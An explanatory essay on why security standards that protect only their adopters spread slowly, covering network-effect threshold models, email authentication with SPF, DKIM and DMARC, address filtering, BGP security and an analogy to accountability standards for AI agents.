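# How security standards that protect only their adopters spread, from email authentication to AI-agent accountability

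## Who a security standard protects when only some adopt it

A security standard is a published specification for how separately run computers protect their dealings with one another. The internet's early protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, mostly provided no proof of who had sent what. Engineers have since written standards that add such proof to email, websites and the routing of traffic, and are now doing the same for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. Many of these standards protect only their adopters, and only when those adopters deal with each other. Their value to one user therefore changes as others adopt them, which economists call a network effect. Ozment and Schechter (2006) argued in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that the first adopters may get back less than they spend, so a standard that would benefit nearly everyone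 can fail to spread.

In standards for proving identity, a signer attaches proof of identity or authority to a message or request, and a verifier checks that proof. An adopter signs, verifies, or does both. Independent organisations rarely adopt a standard on the same day, so adopters and non-adopters share one network for years, sometimes decades. This period is called partial deployment.

### How email names its sender

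An email names its sender in a From line, with an address such as alice@example.com, and the reader's mail program displays that line. The sender's software fills it in, and the basic mail protocol does not check it, just as a postal service does not check the return address on an envelope. A fraudster anywhere can therefore write a bank's address there. The part after the @ sign is a domain, a name that a person or organisation has registered. Whoever controls the domain can vouch for mail that uses it.

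The holder of a domain publishes records in the domain name system (DNS), a public directory spread over many servers, where any computer can look them up. The most familiar record gives the numerical address of the machine behind a name. Ozment and Schechter describe two others that matter for email. One lists the machines from which the domain's mail may come. The other contains a public key, a number that lets anyone check the domain's signatures but not forge them. The email standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC all rest on such records. They prove only control of a name, so a swindler who registers a lookalike domain can send mail from it with valid signatures.

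### Stand-alone, public and adopter-only benefits

Security measures differ in who benefits when only one party adopts them. Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for giving commands to a distant computer over an encrypted connection, benefits a firm whether or not other firms adopt it. The same administrators manage the employees' machines and the servers that employees log in to, so they can change both ends together. According to Ozment and Schechter, the firm then gets the full benefit almost immediately.

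A security standard that protects only its adopters can fail because buyers find it too expensive or have never heard of it. It can also succeed within many organisations without spreading beyond them. Engineers designed IPsec to encrypt and authenticate any internet traffic, but managing the keys was costly, and organisations mostly used it for virtual private networks, which connect staff to their own employer's server. That use gave outsiders no reason to adopt it.

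When a network filters out forged addresses, it protects other networks. Data crosses the internet in packets, each labeled with the address of the machine that sent it, but the sender can falsify that address. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends queries to public servers with the victim's address as the source, so the servers send their answers, often much larger than the queries, to the victim. *Source Address Validation* (Korczyński and Nosyk, 2023) cites an attack of this type on the software-hosting site GitHub that reached 1.35 terabits per second. To prevent such attacks, each network can discard outgoing packets whose source address does not belong to it. Attackers can then no longer launch them from that network, but attackers elsewhere can still hit it. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as one in which the operator bears the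 cost while the benefits go to the rest of the internet.

This invites free riding. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability that depends on many people's effort as a public good, and individuals tend to shirk in providing it. The paper separates cases where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from cases where it depends on the smallest effort. Address filtering resembles both, because each network that filters removes one place to launch attacks from, but an attacker needs only one that stays open.

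The measurements fit this account well. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), Luckie, Beverly and colleagues analysed tests in which volunteers' computers send forged packets from inside a network to see whether they get out. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let them out, and the researchers found no measurable rise in filtering over the preceding decade. The same project's rolling tally, *State of IP Spoofing*, is published by CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego. It now shows 202 of 777 networks (26%) letting at least some forgeries out. That count excludes tests run from behind address-translating routers, which often block forged packets themselves. The true share may be higher, because operators unaware of the problem are less likely to run the test. Public promises have not changed much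 either. Luckie and colleagues also looked at networks belonging to MANRS, a routing-security initiative whose members commit to good practice. In tests probably run by visitors to those networks, 25% of the networks let forgeries out, compared with 22% of networks in general.

Incentives do not fully explain which filters operators install. A network can also filter inbound traffic, discarding packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside the network. This protects the network that does the filtering, so on a purely economic view operators should install inbound filters first. Yet at least two thirds of the networks that Luckie and colleagues tested lacked them, a far worse record than for outbound filters. Korczyński and Nosyk suggest that reflection attacks drew attention to outbound filtering and left inbound filtering neglected. So operators can neglect a measure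 that benefits them because it gets little attention. Their responses to private warnings also suggest that attention matters. Luckie's team sent 1,877 warnings in bursts and saw no matching bursts of outbound repairs. Inbound repairs fell to one a month when the warnings stopped, which suggests that operators had been acting on news of holes in their own defences. The evidence is thin, though, since inbound repairs jumped again four months later for reasons the researchers could not trace to anything they had done.

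Signed email has neither of these structures. Suppose Alice signs her messages and Bob checks signatures. Bob can detect a forgery in Alice's name, provided he knows that she always signs. Carol does neither, so criminals can impersonate her as easily as before, and she cannot tell a forged message in Alice's name from a real one. This is adopter-only protection, which covers adopters only in their dealings with other adopters. Carol benefits little from other people's adoption unless she joins, and joining would bring her nothing if the people she writes to stay out.

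Some invented figures make the contrast with filtering clearer. Suppose that when a network filters, it loses 3 and its neighbour gains 5. If two neighbouring networks both filter, each ends up 2 ahead, but each would do better by not filtering, whatever the other does. Now suppose that a correspondent who adopts signed email also loses 3, but that two correspondents each gain 5 only if both adopt. If both do, each is again 2 ahead, and neither wants to drop out. Getting both to adopt is harder, because a lone adopter loses 3. Free riders need a rule or a payment to keep them contributing, whereas correspondents facing a coordination problem may need only a good reason to believe that others will adopt too.

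Coordination is still difficult. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare several security standards that spread slowly after the technology was ready. One is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name system records so that computers can detect tampering. It dates from 2005, but adoption is still below 10%, partly, they argue, because of collective-action problems. Operators also faced costs in adopting these standards, and slow uptake alone does not show how much of the delay came from each cause.

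### Why protection needs both ends

Email signatures protect people only when senders sign their mail and receivers check the signatures. Likewise, a domain holder who signs records with DNSSEC helps only users whose software verifies them. Ozment and Schechter compare the two sides of DNSSEC to video recorders and rental shops. More recorders in homes made it worthwhile for shops to stock tapes, which in turn made it worthwhile to own a recorder.

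An example with hypothetical figures shows how much this reduces protection during partial deployment. Suppose half of senders sign and half of receivers check, independently of each other, with mail spread evenly among them. The standard then protects 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of exchanges, where an exchange is a pairing of the domain named in a message with the mailbox that receives it. If the receivers that check instead hold 80% of all mailboxes, it protects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

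| State of the exchange | Receivers with 50% of mailboxes check | Receivers with 80% of mailboxes check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sender signs, receiver checks | 25% | 40% |
| Sender signs, receiver does not check | 25% | 10% |
| Sender does not sign, receiver checks | 25% | 40% |
| Neither | 25% | 10% |

In general, if a share *s* of mail comes from signers and a share *v* goes to verifiers, the protected share is *s* × *v*. Early in adoption, when both shares are 10%, the standard protects only 1% of mail, although 19% has an adopter at one end or the other. Because the shares measure traffic rather than organisations, a few very large mailbox providers can raise *v* from 50% to 80%, which increases every signer's coverage at no further expense to the signer. But the protected share cannot exceed *s*. If half of mail is unsigned, that half stays unprotected even if every receiver checks.

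Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Organisations that sign may also be the ones that check, and they may write mostly to each other, as banks in one country might. In the 50% case, the protected share could range from zero, if none of the signed mail went to organisations that check, to 50%, if all of it did. Early adopters can therefore get far more from a standard than the average if they already deal heavily with one another, and far less if their correspondents are scattered.

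Designers of new standards can plan for partial adoption. *Gap Analysis, Problem Statement, and Requirements for Inter-Domain SAV* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for future methods of address filtering between networks. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols. Under these requirements, a new method must not assume that everyone will adopt it, and it should give early adopters some effective filtering.

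### AI agents, their operators and their counterparties

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by making requests, buying things or sending messages. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and would be held responsible for what it does. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a shop, a bank, the recipient of a message or another agent. If a travel company runs an agent that books hotel rooms for its customers, the company is the operator and the hotel is the counterparty. The booking request the hotel receives does not have to show whether a program or a person sent it, which company runs the program, or whether the customer agreed to the price.

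An agent accountability standard is a shared technical or contractual specification that supplies at least some of these facts: which agent acted, for whom, with what authority, and what it did. When the standard relies on proof attached to a request, the agent or its operator signs the request and the hotel verifies it. As with email, each side's benefit depends on how many on the other side have adopted the standard. The travel company gains little by signing if few hotels check, and a hotel that refuses unsigned requests turns away business if few agents sign them.

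Bucknall and colleagues give some support to the comparison with older protocols, arguing that agent protocols are subject to the same network effects as internet protocols. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which agents use outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. About fifteen months later, it had more than 70,000 potential servers. The internet took roughly two decades to reach that many machines. But they note that companies built agent protocols commercially within months, whereas the internet's protocols came out of decades of publicly funded research. They also argue that the conditions for a security deficit are present in MCP, but do not claim to have measured one.

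That speed does not show who would be unprotected while a standard for agents spread. In the invented case where half sign and half check, three quarters of exchanges stay exposed, and two thirds of those have an adopter at one end, so adopters can still be attacked through anyone who has not adopted. Non-adopters are exposed in every exchange, and some may not have adopted because the burden was too great. Bucknall and colleagues report that deploying HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, was prohibitively burdensome for many smaller actors. Does adoption by others simply fail to help these parties, or do attackers turn towards them as adopters become harder to attack?

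## The adoption threshold: how benefits, costs and other adopters interact

In either case, a party outside a standard stays exposed until joining is worthwhile for it, which depends partly on who has already joined. The adoption threshold, also called critical mass, is the share of adopters above which adopting is worthwhile for the next party without outside help. Ozment and Schechter built their 2006 paper around a model of this threshold that is simple enough to work through by hand.

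### Why a group that would gain may never start

In the model, each user i in an existing network's set of users, U, can deploy a security technology at a fixed cost cᵢ. If A is the set of adopters, including i, then user i receives a benefit bᵢ(A). Ozment and Schechter assume that an adopter's benefit never falls when others join, so bᵢ(B) is at least as large as bᵢ(A) whenever B contains everyone in A.

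Adoption by a group improves social welfare when the sum of bᵢ(A) − cᵢ over its members is positive. That can happen even though some members lose, because their own costs exceed their own benefits. But users do not decide by looking at the sum. In the model they can see who has adopted, can adopt instantly and pay no penalty for waiting, so each of them waits until her own benefit exceeds her own cost. A group of n users therefore adopts only if some order u₁, u₂, …, uₙ exists in which every newcomer already gains on joining:

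bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

where Aᵢ is the set of the first i users in that order.

Suppose four firms can each adopt signed email at a cost of 3, and each adopter gains 2 for every other firm that has adopted. If all four adopt, each gains 6 and ends up 3 ahead. But the first firm to adopt would lose 3, and the second would gain 2 and still be 1 short. A firm comes out ahead immediately only if two others have already adopted, which gives it a gain of 4. If firms adopt only when they would come out ahead immediately, all four stay out, even though they would all be better off adopting together. If something brings in two of them, the other two will follow on their own, and all four will end up 3 ahead.

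### Two benefit curves and their thresholds

To plot the benefit of adoption as a curve, Ozment and Schechter assume that it depends only on the share x of users who have adopted, regardless of who they are, and that every adopter gets the same benefit B(x). The threshold is then the point where the benefit curve crosses the cost line.

One version of the curve comes from Metcalfe's law, which values a network of n users at n − 1 for each user, one unit for every possible partner. In a large population, this gives a straight line, B(x) = Mx, where M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. Odlyzko and Tilly argued that a growing network brings diminishing returns, and they let its value to each user grow with the logarithm of n. The corresponding curve is B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1 so that it also ends at M.

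Setting benefit equal to cost gives a threshold of c/M on the straight line and (e^c − 1)/(e^M − 1) on the logarithmic curve. With M = 3, Q is about 19.1 and the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost per user | Threshold, linear benefit | Threshold, logarithmic benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.25 | 75% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 6% |

Halving the cost of adoption from 1.5 to 0.75 halves the threshold when benefits are linear but cuts it by about two thirds when they are logarithmic, because the logarithmic curve is steepest at the start. When a tenth of users have adopted, an adopter gets a benefit of 0.3 in the linear case and about 1.07 in the logarithmic case. Even with logarithmic benefits and a cost of 0.75, about 600 users in a population of 10,000 would have to join at a loss before the standard could spread unaided. A lone adopter in that population would get nothing in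 the linear case and about 0.002 in the logarithmic case.

It is unclear which curve best describes the benefit of a security standard. A signer's protection grows in proportion to the share of its mail that reaches verifiers, so the benefit rises in a straight line if every new verifier handles the same amount of mail. If the largest mailbox providers adopt early, the benefit rises steeply and then flattens, like the logarithmic curve. If they adopt last, it stays low for longer than it would on a straight line.

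The logarithmic percentages also depend on the units used for benefit and cost. Doubling both should not change anyone's decision, and with the straight line the threshold stays at 50%. With the logarithmic formula, however, it drops from 18% to about 5%, because M sets the bend of the curve as well as its height. These figures illustrate the possible effect of curvature and are not estimates for any real standard.

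### Resting points, differing thresholds and expectations

With M = 3, a cost of 1.5 and the straight line, nobody wants to join at 0% adoption, and nobody regrets joining at 100%. Both are equilibria, meaning no single user has a reason to change course. At 50%, adopters break even, but if adoption rises slightly, everyone is better off adopting, and if it falls slightly, everyone is better off abstaining. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs found the same pattern in 1974 for telephone-like services, where the same price can result in a very small network or a large one. Low adoption is therefore poor evidence that people do not want a standard.

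Real users differ in their costs and in what they stand to gain, so each has its own threshold. In a group of ten organisations, one might adopt unprompted, another once one other has adopted, another once two others have, and so on up to nine. All ten would then adopt, one after another. But if the organisation that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, only the first adopts, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about crowds in 1978. Two industries with nearly identical costs and attitudes can therefore end up with very different levels of adoption, and even an accurate average threshold would be a poor predictor of adoption in either.

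The standstill among the four firms also depends on each firm considering only what others have already done. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in a 1985 model that Ozment and Schechter describe as the closest to their own, let firms act on what they expect others to do. If three of the four firms had adopted, the last would join them, because it would gain 6 for a cost of 3. The third firm can foresee this and count on 6 as well, and by the same reasoning so can the second and the first, so all four adopt. When firms are identical and know each other's situation, Farrell and Saloner predict that a better standard always replaces the existing one, even if that one is widely used. They attribute inertia to incomplete information. If the first firm thinks that either everyone will follow or nobody will, it stands to gain 3 or lose 3, so it adopts only if it thinks the first outcome is more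 likely. Four banks might become confident enough by talking to one another, but the holders of millions of domain names have no comparable way of learning one another's plans.

Expectations can also lead to too much adoption. Farrell and Saloner showed that firms may adopt a standard when doing so is not socially beneficial, so crossing the adoption threshold does not prove a standard's worth. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied the role of sponsors, firms that own a technology and will spend money to establish it. They concluded that, without sponsors, the technology that is superior today is likely to dominate. This is discouraging for open security standards, which seldom have an owner who could recover such spending and which offer new adopters little until others have joined.

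Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned whether any of this amounts to market failure. According to Ozment and Schechter, they accept that network effects are pervasive but see little evidence that they cause markets to fail, since property rights, private negotiation or government intervention can lead people to take the wider benefits into account. The four firms, for example, could sign a contract to adopt together. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed several of the historical cases offered as proof.

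Ozment and Schechter's partial answer is that the gains from a security technology are often spread over so many users that nobody can collect from the winners to compensate the losers. They also cite a study by Saloner and Andrea Shepard, in which larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones, as evidence that such externalities exist. I do not think the study supports that conclusion.

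A large bank captures much of the benefit of its own network, so large banks' early adoption suggests that network effects influence timing. But large banks may simply have had more to spend, and their early adoption does not establish that small banks adopted too late from society's point of view. A stalled standard is a market failure only if its total benefits exceed its total costs, which is seldom known.

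### Six interventions and the curves they move

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a standard past its adoption threshold. Some raise the benefits of adopting or lower the costs, and others bring in enough adopters at once to pass it.

| Intervention | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Global mandate | Raises the benefit curve for all users by the penalty that adopters avoid |
| Partial mandate | Raises the benefit curve for a limited group of early adopters |
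| Bundling | Adds the benefit of a complementary technology to the benefit curve, and its cost to the cost line |
| Subnetwork adoption | Leaves both in place; one organisation large enough to pass the threshold adopts internally |
| Coordination | Leaves both in place; a coalition passes the threshold together |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost line |

Under a global mandate, if the first adopter gets no other benefit, the penalty must exceed the full cost of adopting. In the example with a cost of 1.5 and the logarithmic curve, the penalty must exceed 1.5 at the outset, but only about 0.43 once a tenth of users have adopted. Those who still lose on balance will resist unless somebody pays their costs.

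A partial mandate needs to cover only enough users to reach the threshold, 18% in the same example, and the rest should then adopt without being required to. If it covers too few, adoption doesn't spread beyond them. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it spread widely among merchants and financial institutions. But in 2006 Ozment and Schechter reported fewer than 300,000 certificates for HTTPS servers, compared with 40 million names registered under .com alone, which puts adoption at roughly less than 1%.

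Bundling works best when the added technology benefits early adopters, who get least from the standard itself. Subnetwork adoption also relies on an early benefit, in this case within one organisation. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and those machines then gave outsiders a reason to buy. The private networks built on IPsec did not give outsiders a similar reason to adopt it. A coalition can create a larger starting group than any one member could, but someone has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and enforce it.

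In the example, a subsidy of 0.75 lowers the threshold from 18% to 6% but does not remove it, because the earliest adopters still lose. If the subsidy is combined with a partial mandate, the mandate has to bind only a third as many adopters as it would without the subsidy. Ozment and Schechter expected a similar combination, together with bundling, to work for DNSSEC, but left open how quickly.

### Who adopts can matter more than how many

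A government planning a partial mandate has to choose whom to bind, and a curve that counts all adopters alike cannot guide that choice. *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2012) models technologies that work between two networks only if every network on the path between them has adopted. In the model, a network adopts once doing so would put it in a connected group of adopters of at least a certain size. For example, the network at the right-hand end of a row of six might require a group of at least four, including itself. It stays out if the three networks at the left-hand end adopt, because two non-adopters separate it from them, but it joins if its three nearest neighbours adopt, even though half of the row has already adopted in both cases.

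Goldberg and Liu looked for the smallest set of early adopters that would eventually lead all other networks to adopt. Finding that set exactly is computationally hard, but they proved that growing a single connected group requires at most twice as many early adopters as the best possible plan. When separate groups merge in the best plan, a single network links them. Making each linking network an early adopter keeps the group connected. There are never more linking networks than original early adopters, because each separate group needed at least one early adopter to start.

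Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), had already simulated such a process for internet routing. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach and by what path. Plain BGP does not check these claims, so a network can announce a path that does not exist and attract other people's traffic. Secure versions let a network validate a path only if every network along it has adopted them, so early adopters get almost no security for their expense.

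Gill and colleagues therefore relied on a different motive, the money internet service providers earn by carrying traffic for customers. If adopters prefer a fully secure path when two paths are otherwise equally good, a provider that adopts can take traffic from a rival that has not.

The simulation ran on a map of about 36,000 networks. About 85% were stubs, networks such as a university's that have no customers of their own. In each round, every provider estimated how much more customer traffic it could expect to carry if it adopted the protocol, and it adopted if the increase exceeded a threshold, θ, which represented the cost of adoption. Providers that adopted also gave their stub customers a lightweight, one-way version of the protocol, with which a stub signs its own announcements but does not check anyone else's.

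In the main case θ was 5%. The simulation started with ten adopters, less than 0.03% of all networks: five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and the five best-connected carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. It ended with 85% of networks secure. Providers that joined in the first nine rounds mostly did so to win traffic from rivals, while later ones increasingly joined to recover traffic they had lost. At the end only 8% of providers were more than 5% above their starting point, but those that never adopted were on average 13% below theirs, so for most providers the reward for adopting was avoiding that loss.

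In the simulation, 85% of networks adopted but only 65% of paths were secure, because a path is secure only if every network along it adopts. If just the two ends had to adopt, about 72% of paths (0.85 × 0.85) would be secure.

With θ below 5%, almost any starting group led to the same 85% adoption. From 10% upwards, the choice of starting group became critical, and the five best-connected carriers had far more influence than 200 networks picked at random. Starting with only the five content companies led to about as much adoption as having no starting group, because the large carriers handled two to nine times as much traffic as those companies did. At a θ of 50%, even the 200 best-connected networks brought adoption only to 53%, and 96% of those adopters were stubs running the cheap version, so competition had little to do with the result.

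The simulations also showed that providers could have reason to switch security off after adopting it, which Ozment and Schechter's model rules out. When providers earned money on traffic arriving from their customers, adoption could reroute some of that traffic onto links that earned nothing. Gill and colleagues found that at least 10% of providers could at some point have a reason to switch security off for at least one destination. They thought providers would rarely want to switch it off across a whole network, but proved that adoption could in principle go back and forth indefinitely.

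Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, attacked the routing assumptions. In the simulations, providers preferred routes through paying customers to routes through peers, which are networks that exchange traffic free of charge. Bush wrote on a network operators' mailing list that several of the largest carriers had preferred peers for decades. Goldberg (2011), replying under the same title, said that the paper was about which deployment strategy would get as many networks as possible to adopt. That narrows the claim but does not fully answer the objection, because wrong assumptions about routing may lead to the wrong strategy. Gill and colleagues had cautioned that the model could not predict actual deployment, and that the results were probably too optimistic if many networks keep a second provider only as a backup.

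### How much protection partial adoption brings

The adopters needed to spread a standard can differ from those needed to protect people with it. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, measured protection directly, as the share of networks that still send traffic to its true destination during an attack. In the attack they studied, the attacker falsely announces a direct link to the victim over plain BGP. They compared path validation with a lighter measure, origin authentication, which checks only that the network at the end of a path is entitled to the addresses it announces. With origin authentication alone, at least 60% of networks on average avoided the attacker, because the false path is one step longer than a genuine announcement would be.

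The improvement over 60% depended on how adopters ranked security against cost and path length. In a survey of 100 network operators, 10% said they would put security first, 20% would put it after cost but ahead of length, and 41% would use it only to choose between routes equal in both. The rest did not answer. If everyone used security only to break such ties, no choice of adopters could raise the protected share above 75%. The maximum was 89% if everyone put security after cost but ahead of length, and close to 100% if everyone put it first.

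Actual gains were often far below those ceilings. The researchers secured all 13 top-tier carriers (which buy no connectivity from anyone), the next 100 largest carriers, and all their stubs, together about half of all networks. Protection rose by about 24 percentage points if adopters ranked security first, but only slightly under either of the other rankings.

The reason is a downgrade attack, in which a network that has a secure route to a destination can still switch to the attacker's false one because it looks cheaper or shorter. The largest carriers suffer most, because most networks pay for the links they use to reach them, and networks that rank routes by cost first will choose a false route that uses a free link. Securing the 13 top-tier carriers and their stubs, about 20% of all networks, improved protection for the secured destinations by less than 0.2 points under the route rankings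 that operators favoured. Securing the 13 largest second-tier carriers and their stubs, a slightly smaller group, improved it by about 1 point.

The two sets of simulations are in tension. Gill and colleagues recommended the top-tier carriers as early adopters because their traffic pulls others in, and asked adopters to use security only as a tie-breaker because that requires little of them. Lychev and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, found that the tie-breaking rule adds little protection and that the top-tier carriers are poor choices for early adopters. Both findings can hold at once, because a standard might spread quickly among networks that get very little security from it, as long as it wins them traffic. One remedy Lychev and colleagues suggest is for islands of adopters to coordinate by agreeing to put security first for routes among themselves.

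Their work also complicates the idea that a standard protects only its adopters, because adoption can harm or help outsiders. In one example, a Polish provider that had not adopted was safe until its supplier adopted. The supplier then switched to a longer, secure route, which left the attacker's false route as the shorter of the two offered to the Polish provider, and the provider took it. Ozment and Schechter assume only that adopters do not lose when others join, and their model does not include harm to outsiders. Such harm was relatively rare in the simulations. Outsiders more often benefited, because a supplier that avoided a false route kept its customers off it too.

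Later simulations give only limited support to the idea that the choice of adopters matters for protection. *Ain't How You Deploy* (2024) compared ways of placing several routing defences, with 200 runs at each of five adoption levels for every combination of attack, defence and placement. Placing defences in a core group of 19 networks worked better in some combinations, but usually no placement did better than the others. The paper still favours the core group because equipping 19 networks is much simpler than equipping nearly all of them.

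### Assumed and measured thresholds

Almost none of the thresholds in this literature were measured. Ozment and Schechter drew their curves to illustrate an argument and did not fit them to data. Gill and colleagues had no figures for what adoption would cost each provider, so they tried values of θ from 0 to 50%, using the same value for every provider. Goldberg and Liu wrote in 2012 that researchers were still working on obtaining data on networks' thresholds. They doubted that a central authority could ever collect them all, because companies keep such information private and many networks are in distant and possibly uncooperative countries. In the survey that Lychev and colleagues used, real operators were asked how they would rank routes, but not how many others would have to adopt before they did.

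It is hard to infer a standard's adoption threshold from adoption records. If a standard stalls at 10%, its threshold may lie higher, or the remaining users may have little to gain from it at any level of adoption. If it takes off at 10%, the cause may be a fall in cost or a new requirement at the same time. Separating these explanations would require a period in which adoption changed but costs and rules did not. Even that would not be enough for email, because part of the cost depends on adoption. A receiver who refuses unsigned messages cuts off every honest sender who has not yet adopted the standard, and there are fewer such senders as adoption grows.

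## Why a missing signature proves little until senders declare a policy

Authentication is hard to add to a network already in use because some honest senders have not adopted it. If every sender signed, a receiver could treat any message without a valid signature as forged. While only some do, as Ozment and Schechter point out, some genuine messages carry no proof, and a receiver cannot tell them from forgeries. Suppose Bob, who checks signatures, gets an unsigned message in Alice's name. Alice wants him to reject it if she signs all her mail, but to read it if she has never signed anything. Bob has to know which is true to choose correctly, and he cannot learn that from the message.

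Bob could accept all unsigned mail or refuse all of it, but either rule causes problems. If he accepts it, a forger only has to leave the signature off. *Requirements for a DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signing Practices Protocol* (Thomas, 2007) calls this a bid-down attack, in which the attacker defeats an optional protection by not using it. Signatures would still help Bob recognise Alice's real mail, but they would not keep any forgeries out. If he refuses unsigned mail, he stops the forgeries but also loses real mail from everyone who has not adopted signing, which at the start is nearly everyone.

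### How refusing unsigned mail raises the threshold

In the earlier example with a cost of 1.5, the adoption threshold was 50% with linear benefits and 18% with logarithmic ones. If an adopter who refuses unsigned mail loses a further 3 when nobody else has adopted, and this loss falls linearly to zero as others adopt, the total cost at an adoption share of x is 1.5 + 3(1 − x). The threshold then rises to 75% with linear benefits and about 64% with logarithmic ones. These figures are invented, but they show that a standard with large early benefits can lose most of its advantage, because the loss from refusing mail is also largest early on.

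Bob could avoid this loss if he knew who signs. He could phone Alice to ask, but a company handling mail for millions of people cannot do that. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter wrote that the internet had no general, secure way to find out whether a sender had adopted a security standard. Thomas set out requirements for such a method, in which domain holders would publish their signing practice and receivers would look it up when a signature was missing or broken.

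Thomas wanted domain holders to be able to make a weaker or a stronger declaration. With the weaker one, a domain holder says it signs all its mail but some signatures may break in transit, so a receiver can treat an unsigned message with some suspicion. With the stronger one, which a bank might use for its account statements, the domain holder adds that its signatures should arrive intact, which gives the receiver reason to be much more suspicious.

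### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC treat a genuine message and a forgery

Email now relies on three standards for this. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) provide the proof, and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) provides the declaration. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies the current version of DMARC, which the Internet Engineering Task Force issued in May 2026 as RFC 9989.

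Suppose a bank holds the domain bank.example and lists, in an SPF record, the machines that may send its mail. Before handing over a message, the sending machine gives a return address for delivery failures, called the envelope sender, which readers rarely see. The receiver uses SPF to check whether the machine may send mail for the domain in that address, not the domain in the From line. The bank uses mail.bank.example for its return addresses, so it publishes the SPF record there.

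For DKIM, the bank publishes a public key, and its mail server uses the matching private key to sign the text of each message and some of its headers (the lines before the text, such as From and Subject). The signature includes the name of the signing domain. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes this as a way for the domain's owner to claim some responsibility for the message. Any domain owner can do this, so a valid signature may come from a domain unrelated to the one in the From line.

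DMARC connects both checks to the From line. The bank publishes a policy record under the name _dmarc.bank.example, which might contain this text:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The first item is the DMARC version, and the second is the bank's policy for mail that fails. The third is an address where receivers can send summary reports on mail in the bank's name.

When the bank emails Bob a genuine statement, Bob's mail provider finds the sending machine on the SPF list, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It then tests alignment by checking whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the From line. Under relaxed alignment, the default, two names match if they belong to the same organisation's domain, as mail.bank.example and bank.example do. Strict alignment requires identical names. The bank's statement has an aligned pass from both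 SPF and DKIM, though one would be enough.

A careless forger might put the bank's address in the From line and send the message unsigned from a machine that is not on the list, in which case both checks would fail. A more careful forger could register crook.example, publish an SPF record for it and sign the message with its key. Both checks would then pass, but only for crook.example, which does not align with the domain Bob sees.

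| | Genuine statement | Careful forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | bank.example | bank.example |
| Domain of the envelope sender | mail.bank.example | crook.example |
| SPF result | Pass, aligned | Pass, not aligned |
| Domain in the DKIM signature | bank.example | crook.example |
| DKIM result | Pass, aligned | Pass, not aligned |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

The provider consults the bank's policy only if a message fails. With a policy of none, the bank expresses no preference, and the provider handles the message as it would have without the policy. With quarantine, the bank says it considers such mail suspicious, and the provider typically puts the message in the spam folder. With reject, the bank says it considers the failure a clear sign of misuse and asks the provider to turn the message away. All of these are requests, and Herr and Levine leave the final decision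 to the receiver, who may accept a message that fails or refuse one that passes.

### How the policy record separates adopters from non-adopters

With DMARC, Bob's provider can refuse forgeries of the bank's mail while still accepting mail from Carol, who has adopted nothing. When a message arrives in Carol's name, the provider finds no policy record and does not apply DMARC. Her mail goes through the ordinary spam filters, and so do forgeries in her name, because DMARC protects only adopters. Since the provider no longer has to refuse non-adopters' mail to provide that protection, the additional loss of 3 in the numerical example disappears and the threshold returns to 50% or 18%. The only remaining loss of this kind comes from refusing adopters' genuine mail when it fails the checks.

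The policy record also shifts work to the sender. Before the bank can safely ask for rejection, it must find every system that sends mail in its name, including forgotten servers and outside contractors' systems. Herr and Levine advise domain holders to start with a policy of "none" and use the reports to find genuine mail that fails. They warn that this monitoring may take many months.

Thomas warned in 2007 that an attacker could get around a policy covering only bank.example by inventing a subdomain with no policy record, such as alerts.bank.example. DMARC therefore extends an organisation's policy to its subdomains, and under RFC 9989 the organisation can set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. DMARC does not check the display name, the free text beside the address, so a forger can put the bank's name there and use an unrelated address.

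An attacker who can block answers from the domain name system can keep a receiver from finding a policy record, and DNSSEC cannot prevent the blocking. If the lookup fails temporarily, the receiver must either deliver the message or ask the sending machine to try again later. The receiver must therefore be able to trust the lookup before it can treat a missing policy record as good evidence that the sender has not adopted the standard.

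### Why forwarding and mailing lists cause failures

DMARC works best when mail goes directly from the sender to the receiver. Suppose Jones has given the bank an address at her old university, which forwards her mail to another mailbox. The university's machine is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. If the university substitutes its own return address, SPF may pass, but only for the university's domain, which does not align with the bank's. The DKIM signature usually survives because the university does not change the message. Herr and Levine therefore say that a domain with a policy of reject must sign its mail rather than rely on SPF alone.

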